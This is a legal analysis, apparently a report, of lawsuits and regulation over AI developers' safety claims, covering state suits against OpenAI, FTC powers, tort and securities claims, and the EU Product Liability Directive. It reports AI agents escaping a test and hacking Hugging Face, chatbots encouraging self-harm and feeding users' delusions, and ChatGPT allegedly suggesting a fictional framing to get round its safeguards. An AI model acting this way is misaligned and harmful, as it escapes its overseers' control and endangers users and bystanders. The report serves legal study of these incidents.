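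The remedies Florida wants include penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, a court order and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also wants the court to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

The parties spent the first months disputing which court should hear the case. Florida had anticipated the dispute and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for an order stopping OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's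 Models*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI deceived people into thinking ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing while it undermined safety for profit. Texas sued later that month over deceptive safety marketing and failure to protect young users, according to Kite's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (2026). It wants $10,000 per violation, independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors, according to WBAP's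 *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger limits on conversations about suicide and sex. The Associated Press notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. If so, OpenAI can argue against a court order, since a judge has less reason to restrict a product that the company has already fixed. The new version does not excuse an earlier false claim, however. The watchdog group Common Sense Media also reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended, so OpenAI's statements about them could lead to another deception claim.

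None of these cases appears to have reached a ruling on whether OpenAI's claims were misleading. The breadth of the states' suits is also a practical problem. A judge can decide fairly quickly whether a particular parental control worked as advertised, but deciding whether ChatGPT as a whole was "safe" will take much longer, and OpenAI will argue that the word had no precise meaning.

### California and the Hugging Face incident

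California's suit of 16 November concerns the safety of OpenAI's own experiments, especially the July test in which its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Xinhua reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The incident happened during testing, and the victim discovered it within days. The case will show whether a court accepts that a developer's general assurances about safety can be deceptive, but it will reveal little about how well that theory works when harm to users takes years to appear.

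The California Attorney General's Office alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The office also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI claimed constant oversight, those missed signs are good evidence that the claim was false. OpenAI's exact words will matter, because "we monitor our models" is a much weaker promise than "we watch every test".

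OpenAI could also argue that the assurances were not material. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write letters may never have read how the company isolates its research models, and might have subscribed anyway. California's best reply is that businesses connect OpenAI's products to their own computers and have reason to care whether its agents break into other systems. California doesn't have to produce a customer who relied on the assurances, but it must show that reasonable members of the public were likely to be misled about something that mattered to them.

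The state points out that OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings help prove that OpenAI knew the risk, but they also make it hard to accuse the company of hiding the danger in general. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit filed four days before the state's by four nonprofits against five developers, also relies on the companies' own alarming statements, including the estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that there is a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". A developer that speaks this way has not told the public that its technology is harmless. The stronger, narrower deception claim is that the company admitted the danger but exaggerated its control over it.

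California does not appear to have used SB 53. The complaint's title page cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists no SB 53 violation among the claims. The state could have included one under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" business practices and lets the state base claims on violations of other statutes. California instead used public nuisance as the unlawful practice and also alleged fraudulent and unfair conduct.

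Suing under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53 has advantages for the state. A judge can order OpenAI to change its practices, which SB 53 does not provide for. The law also has none of SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and no express exception for statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. The state may add SB 53 later if it gets the internal records it says OpenAI withheld in the subpoena dispute. For now, the case will not settle what it means to "comply with" a safety framework.

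Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, plus restitution and the surrender of profits. The state also wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, a request Vinyas calls "somewhat underspecified" compared with the more specific demands in some other states' suits. OpenAI's defence that other labs have found the same problem may make an order against one company look unfair, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately. The case is at an early stage.

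### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is an old claim against conduct that interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. It does not require a false statement. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the problem or pay for removing it.

California's nuisance claim treats the owners of hacked systems, and everyone with an internet-connected device, as the affected community. Vinyas contrasts this with most other states' suits, which use the rogue-agent incidents mainly to argue that OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users. The nuisance theory better fits bystanders such as Hugging Face's customers, because it doesn't require them to have read anything OpenAI wrote.

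California's lead-paint case is the most encouraging precedent for harm that appears late. Local governments brought a public nuisance suit against paint makers whose predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was hazardous. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the companies' liability for homes built before 1951, and in 2019 they settled for $305 million. The governments had to prove that the companies' promotion was a substantial factor in creating the hazard, but they did not have to match each poisoned child with a manufacturer. A nuisance claim therefore still requires proof of causation, though for a population rather than for each individual.

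Other courts have been unwilling to extend nuisance claims this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI would rely on that reasoning against the nuisance claims over ChatGPT. The reasoning is a weaker defence to the Hugging Face attack, which came from OpenAI's own operations rather than from a customer's use of its product. OpenAI's better argument there is that the danger has passed, because it has since isolated its tests more strictly, restricted their internet access and added monitoring. California's main answer is the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the state, but the strength of that answer depends on how many happened after those changes.

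### A completed case: New Mexico and Meta

New Mexico's case against Meta is the closest parallel to have reached a verdict. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta had misled the public about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for children. At the trial in early 2026, its lawyers compared public assurances by Mark Zuckerberg and other executives with internal research and the testimony of former employees. They argued that Meta had failed to disclose what it knew about sexual exploitation, content about suicide and the number of users under 13.

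The state also gathered evidence that did not depend on Meta's files. Its investigators opened accounts posing as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. An attorney general could test a chatbot similarly, by having investigators pose as distressed teenagers in long conversations and comparing its responses with the company's description of its safeguards.

Meta replied that it told users some harmful content got past its systems and that it worked hard to remove such content. On 24 March 2026 the jury found for the state, deciding that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it would appeal.

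The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, which amounts to 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. A juror told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected and applied the maximum to each. The state therefore did not have to prove 75,000 injuries. The state had sought more than five times the amount awarded, which shows how much the total depends on what a court is willing to count.

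Press reports give a total of $942 million, $567 million more than the jury's penalties. The additional amount appears to come from the second phase of the case, in which a judge considered the state's public-nuisance claim without a jury. Abatement money pays for reducing a continuing harm rather than punishing deception. The jury's $375 million is therefore a better starting point for estimating what a developer might pay for a false safety claim, though it also includes the penalty for unconscionable practices.

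The same uncertainty about how to count violations affects California's suit. If a judge counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted one by each defendant for each of two million Californian subscribers who had received a misleading assurance, it would be $10 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, since judges can set a lower amount per violation and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. But because the range is so wide, lawyers will argue as much about the number of violations as about whether OpenAI misled anyone.

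The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. Meta had years of internal research on teenagers, and several former employees were willing to testify about it. An AI developer may have studied its users much less, and a state can't prove that a company hid findings it never made. New Mexico's verdict also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but it shows that jurors can follow a case built on the difference between what executives said and what their staff knew. The verdict came before Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August.

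### What the FTC can do

The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer of 2026. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency's mid-October demands for documents concern possible violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency does not appear to have sued either company over safety claims. A demand for documents is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the FTC often closes investigations without bringing a case.

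If the FTC did bring such a suit, it might win very little money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had long used to recover consumers' money in federal court allows only orders to stop the conduct. The remaining route to refunds is slower because the FTC must usually win an administrative case first, then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

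The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can seek civil penalties, currently a little over $50,000 per violation, from a company that breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule. It can also seek them from a company that knew the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a contested case. No such case or rule specifically addresses claims about a frontier model's safety tests, so a first case would probably end as Workado's did, with an order to stop making unsupported claims and no fine.

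The FTC usually cannot penalize a developer for a first false claim, though an FTC order would still be useful because later violations would carry penalties. State suits are the greater financial threat to a developer because states can seek penalties for the first false claim.

The FTC may also be reluctant to bring these cases. In December 2025 it cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. The order concerned a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, not false claims by Rytr about its own product, so cancelling it did not mean giving up on deception cases. The FTC completed the Workado case under the same administration, which suggests it will still act on numerical claims.

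An executive order of December 2025 told the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining how the FTC Act applies to AI and when the Act overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026. A policy statement gives the agency's interpretation of the Act, but it does not bind courts or create penalties for a first violation. The order's argument for overriding state laws concerns what a model tells its users, so it should be little help to a developer that a state accuses of lying about its own tests.

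### Free-speech objections

Developers can also argue that the First Amendment protects what they publish about safety. This argument is weak for ordinary advertising, since the Supreme Court has long held that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is stronger for a research paper, a system card or a chief executive's essay on the future of AI, because these contribute to public debate as well as help sell the product.

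California's supreme court dealt with a similar mixture in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and argued that these statements were part of a political debate. The court held that they were commercial speech because a business had made factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. Under that test, a blog post describing how OpenAI isolates its experiments is probably commercial speech, and a prediction that AI will transform society is probably not. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, so a developer could still try to persuade a federal court that California's test is too broad.

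The First Amendment objection is stronger when a state sues over what the chatbot itself wrote. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a suit by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University. She claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from that claim. In 2025 a federal judge in another Florida case, against the chatbot company Character Technologies, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts have not settled the question. States that bring negligence, unfairness or nuisance claims over ChatGPT's conversations will have to address the objection.

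A legal claim about the company's own marketing avoids most of that dispute. It also largely avoids Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, because OpenAI wrote its help pages and advertisements. The remedy can still raise a constitutional problem. An order to stop saying that "every model passes independent tests" is easy to defend if the statement is false. An order forcing OpenAI to publish warnings it disputes, or barring it from developing models without third-party guardrails, as Florida has asked, would need a much stronger justification than proof of one misleading advertisement.

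## Claims by users, bystanders and investors

When a state wins a consumer-protection case, most of the money usually goes to the state, so people who want compensation have to bring their own claims. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets them sue because a developer broke its safety framework. They have to use older kinds of claim, and a published commitment helps much more with some of these than with others.

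| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Use of the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the developer owed a duty of care | Duty, carelessness, injury and its cause | Evidence that the developer foresaw the risk and had a workable precaution |
| Negligent undertaking | People the developer set out to protect | A protective service, careless performance, and either added risk or reliance | May create the duty |
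| Defective design | Users and, in many states, bystanders | A defect in a product, injury and its cause | Evidence of what users expected and what safer design was possible |
| Failure to warn | Mainly users | A known or knowable risk, a poor warning, injury and its cause | Evidence of what the developer knew |
| Misrepresentation | Mainly people who relied on the statement | A false statement of fact, reasonable reliance and a loss | The false statement itself |
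| Warranty | Mainly buyers | A factual promise that was part of the bargain, and its breach | The promise itself |
| Contract | The customer, rarely an outsider | A binding promise, its breach and a loss | Counts only if it is part of the contract |
| Securities fraud | People who bought or sold the company's securities | A false statement that mattered, intent or recklessness, reliance and a loss | The false statement itself |

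### Negligence and voluntary undertakings

A developer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care towards someone to whom it owes a duty. A broken safety promise helps a claimant prove this but isn't enough on its own, because the developer may have promised more than reasonable care requires. A developer that keeps a weak promise can still be negligent.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts ask what was reasonable and not merely what was common. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the owner still lost, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. "Legal force" is a slight overstatement, since the court enforced no written standard, but the ruling does mean that a developer can't excuse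 a weak framework by showing that its rivals' frameworks are equally weak.

A company can also take on a duty by volunteering. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of American case law that many courts follow. Under section 323, anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection must perform it with reasonable care, even for free. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the victim was hurt by relying on the service. Section 324A extends the rule to harm suffered by third parties. It also covers a company that takes over a duty someone else owed the victim, as a software supplier might if it agreed to watch for threats on a school's behalf.

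Courts read these undertakings narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for an affiliated company that made implants. California's supreme court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe by doing this research. A developer could likewise argue that it does not undertake to make its models safe by testing them and publishing the results. A promise to alert a parent when a child's account shows signs of crisis fits section 323 much better, because it offers a particular service to identifiable people. But the section covers only physical harm, so a user who suffered months of delusion without bodily injury might have no claim under it.

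### Defective products

Strict product liability doesn't require proof that the company was careless. In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Published safety claims help show what consumers expected, and a safeguard that the developer described but left out is good evidence that a safer design was possible.

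Claimants can sometimes also rely on safety measures that a developer adopted after the injury. Evidence rules generally bar using these measures to prove negligence, but California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. A family bringing a strict liability claim there can therefore point to parental controls that the developer added after their child's death.

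A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew, or could have known, when it supplied the product. This is a serious obstacle when harm appears late and nobody could have predicted it, but less of one when the developer did predict it. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI discussed the possibility that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. OpenAI might call that disclosure a warning, but a parent could reply that a paragraph in a technical report doesn't warn a teenager.

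### Misrepresentation, warranty and contract

A claimant who sues for misrepresentation over a false safety statement usually has to show that they relied on it. Hardly any users have read a safety framework, so few could show reliance on one. A parent who read a help page about protections for teenagers and allowed a child to use the chatbot because of it has a much better claim.

Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, told users that it would unmask and ban people who harassed others. The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after harassment on the app alleged that it never did. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the family's product liability claims but not their misrepresentation claims, which rested on that promise. Chatbot developers have a weaker Section 230 defence than Yolo did because their own products generate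 the replies.

One person's reliance can support another's claim. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school officials wrote glowing references for an administrator despite allegedly knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. The court allowed a student he allegedly molested at his next school to sue them, even though only the new employer had relied on the references. Someone hurt by a company's AI agent might similarly argue that the company installed it because of the developer's false safety claims.

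In a warranty claim, a factual statement about a product counts as part of the sale. The usual warranty rules cover goods, and it isn't clear that chatbot subscriptions are goods. The developer's own terms can limit contract claims. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI offered ChatGPT "as is", described the terms as the entire agreement, and capped its liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever was greater. Because of the entire-agreement clause, a safety framework on another page of the website is unlikely to be part of the contract. The cap may not apply to every claim, since California law doesn't let a company excuse itself from fraud or wilful injury, minors can cancel many contracts, and a bystander never agreed to the terms.

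Outsiders can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit them, and courts apply this rule strictly when one party is the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public clinics sue over drug makers' pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the clinics had overpaid. A member of the public would find it even harder to enforce the September accord, because it probably isn't a contract.

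Users have a better chance of succeeding with a claim when the loss is small and the same for everyone. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled users about how private their conversations were. Subscribers could bring a similar suit seeking refunds over a false safety claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

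The first major test of these theories was a lawsuit filed in October 2024 by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, the company's founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. Her case relied little on formal safety policies. She attacked statements closer to marketing, such as an app-store rating that presented the product as suitable for children of 12, and chatbots' claims to be real people or licensed therapists.

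Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared the suit to failed claims over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, that product liability law does not cover services or "intangible content and ideas", and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty.

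In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That distinction helps a claimant who relies on a missing safeguard, because an absent age check is a feature of the app. A romantic message from a character looks more like expression, though features and expression will often be hard to separate. Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. She dismissed the claims against Alphabet and the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports.

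Google stayed in the case because of its alleged role in developing the technology. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), K&L Gates reads this as a sign that liability can extend beyond the company that brands the app to companies further up the supply chain. Those could include a developer that licenses its model for use in another company's companion app.

Conway left open the First Amendment status of the chatbot's output but let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution told Bloomberg Law, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative" and that juries shouldn't decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* is too sympathetic to suicide. But a play doesn't adapt to an unhappy reader as a chatbot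 can, and a claim about missing age checks doesn't ask a jury to judge any text.

Garcia settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial, a filing of 7 January 2026 showed, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They do not appear to have reopened it. Conway's ruling binds no other court, and it decided only that the claims could proceed if Garcia's allegations were true. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind might give claimants "false hope".

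### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. They are suing for design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and for unfair competition and wrongful death. They also bring a claim on behalf of Adam's estate.

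The *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines by Edelson PC, relies heavily on OpenAI's published rules. Under guidelines from 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, which required the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation" when users raised mental health. A February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it under a heading about taking extra care. The lawyers argue that OpenAI removed a clear safeguard in order to keep people talking, and that the new rules were themselves the design defect.

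This reading overstates the old guidelines, which restricted harmful content about suicide, not "any discussion" of it. A flat refusal also isn't obviously the safest response to someone in crisis, and the 2024 rules told ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. The family could argue more simply that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's published rules. The February 2025 version still said the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and ChatGPT appears to do both in the chats quoted in the complaint.

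The lawyers also cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 73.5% on refusing self-harm instructions in conversations of several turns. It had scored 100% when testers asked a single question. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The figures show that a more realistic test was possible and that it exposed a weakness. But OpenAI published them in August 2025, after Adam's death, so they don't show what the company knew while he was using the model.

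More direct evidence of knowledge comes from OpenAI's moderation system, which, according to the complaint, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If that is right, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger to Adam, and his family can ask why nothing further happened. The complaint's reliance on the Preparedness Framework is weaker. The lawyers cite reports that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week, but the framework dealt with catastrophic risks, and a longer test for bioweapons would not have helped Adam.

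OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pointed to its terms of use, which require parental consent for minors and forbid users to get around its safeguards. The terms help OpenAI less than Adam's medical history does, because a company that knows teenagers ignore its terms can foresee such violations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT itself also suggested that a fictional purpose would make a question acceptable.

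In February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including any challenge to the claims themselves, until a coordinating judge took over. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points in several courts, but it can slow down those who sued first. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that lawyers expected 50 or more in litigation that could last years. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of them.

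New claimants have learned from OpenAI's answer to the Raines. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four private suits filed on 14 October, one of which concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the evidence supports that description, OpenAI will find it harder to blame his death on something else.

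The coordinated cases may also follow a recent social media verdict. On 9 June 2026 a California judge refused to overturn a jury's multimillion-dollar award against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, rejecting Section 230 and First Amendment arguments. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* cautions that courts may treat chatbots differently and that appeals courts have not yet answered the hardest questions.

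### The duty to strangers

Bystanders have to explain why the developer owed them a duty. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a woman later sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

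American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, with exceptions for some relationships. California's supreme court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable victim must take reasonable steps to protect that victim. But a Florida appeals court refused in 1991 to adopt the same rule for psychiatrists, and a chatbot company's relationship with a user is looser than a doctor's with a patient. If the case is about a failure to warn, OpenAI has the stronger position in Florida.

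The claimant can try to get around this by arguing that OpenAI did something and didn't merely fail to act. Florida recognises a duty when a company's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, and supplying a product that helps a man plan an attack could qualify. In California, bystanders have been able to bring strict product liability claims since 1969. The gunman's own decision to shoot makes causation hard to prove under either theory.

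OpenAI's published commitments do little for these victims. It announced in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, after human review, but the shooting had happened four months earlier, so the victims cannot treat the announcement as an undertaking that protected them. Later victims would also have trouble, because saying that it "might" refer threats is barely a promise. Under section 324A, they would also have to show that OpenAI's carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on its undertaking. Increased danger would be hard to show, because a company that reads a threat and does nothing has usually left the danger as it was.

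A bystander has a stronger claim when the company knew about a particular victim. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over harassment by her former boyfriend, whose delusions GPT-4o had allegedly fed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her claim that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide liability, but after she sued, OpenAI could hardly say that it didn't know who was at risk.

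The same chatbot conversations can lead to claims by both the user and a bystander. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in what Fortune (2025) called the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. His estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 the judge declined to pause that case because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI could therefore owe a duty to Soelberg, as its customer, but not to his mother.

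### Investors

Investors sue over financial losses, so their claims avoid the medical disputes in these cases. Under the main federal fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. When shares trade on an efficient public market, courts presume reliance, on the theory that the price reflected the false statement. Investors in a private company must prove that they relied on the statement.

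Courts distinguish concrete statements from aspirations in investor suits much as they do in consumer cases. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's safety claims, including its published injury rate. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a suit over an insurer's general statements about its commitment to compliance because it considered them too generic for investors to rely on. An AI developer's false claim that "outside experts tested this model before release" would resemble Massey's safety claims, while "safety is central to our mission" is closer to Cigna's general statements.

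Companies can also mislead investors by presenting a known problem as only a possibility. Alphabet told investors that privacy failures could hurt its business after it had allegedly found one in its Google+ network. An appeals court let the resulting suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer should check whether its agents have already escaped control before warning in a prospectus that they "may" do so.

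Investors can sue more easily once a company lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over a materially false registration statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them and usually without proving reliance. The company can reduce the damages, but it bears the burden of proving that something else caused the shares to fall. The legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings.

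Section 11 also makes directors and the banks selling the shares liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. A bank's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for the evidence behind a safety claim before anyone is hurt, and they may get better answers than a regulator would.

No investor suit over a frontier developer's safety statements appears to have reached a ruling. In the closest comparable case, a federal judge in 2024 dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said the company had overstated the safety of its self-driving software.

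Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The board committees that were promised in the September accord would help directors defend themselves, provided that the committees meet and act on what they hear. Any damages go to the company, and neither kind of investor suit compensates the people the product hurt.

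### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have a simpler route. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so they won't have to repeat the argument in *Garcia*. The directive covers software supplied over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, with the help of some legal presumptions.

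Any natural person who suffers covered damage can claim, whether or not they bought the product, so bystanders don't have to establish a separate duty. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health. Someone whose chatbot use led to a diagnosed psychosis could therefore claim, but lost time alone is not covered. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the person used it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the person used the data even partly for professional purposes. Companies cannot claim, and neither can people whose only loss is financial.

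A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a published safety commitment can raise the standard without anyone having to prove they read it. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. It also remains responsible for defects caused after release by updates, or by the lack of necessary ones, while the product is under its control.

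The directive would have been of little use after the Hugging Face attack, because it covers products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. It also gives no claim to a person whose data someone copied but did not damage.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, claimants and developers are likely to dispute when the product reached the market. Developers will want to treat each update as part of the old product, so claimants will look for a change substantial enough to make it a new one. The EU has no equivalent law for claims that depend on a developer's fault.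 As Kierans and colleagues note, it abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so those claims remain under each country's own rules.

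## Proving causation when other causes are present

Under the EU's new directive, as in most American injury claims, the claimant has to prove that the defect or breach caused the harm. People arguing about these cases often merge two questions:

1. Would the harm have happened if the person had never used the product?
2. Would it have happened if the person had used the product and the developer had kept its commitment?

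In the earlier example, a chatbot stopped referring suicidal users to a crisis line, and a user died. His family may prove that the chatbot deepened his despair but lose a claim over the missing referral because he would have ignored one. Conversely, a user who was suicidal before he opened the app might have died even if he had never used it, yet a referral might have saved him.

If the developer promised to withhold a model entirely, asking whether the harm would have happened without the product is the same as asking whether it would have happened had the developer kept its promise. Even then, the developer can argue that the user would have turned to a rival's chatbot. For most commitments, the second question is harder because it concerns a version of the product that nobody used.

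### The legal tests

Claimants have to prove both general and specific causation. General causation means that the product can cause this kind of harm, for example that long conversations with a chatbot can bring on psychosis. Specific causation means that the product caused this person's harm. Experts usually argue about general causation using studies of many people, and about specific causation using the person's own history.

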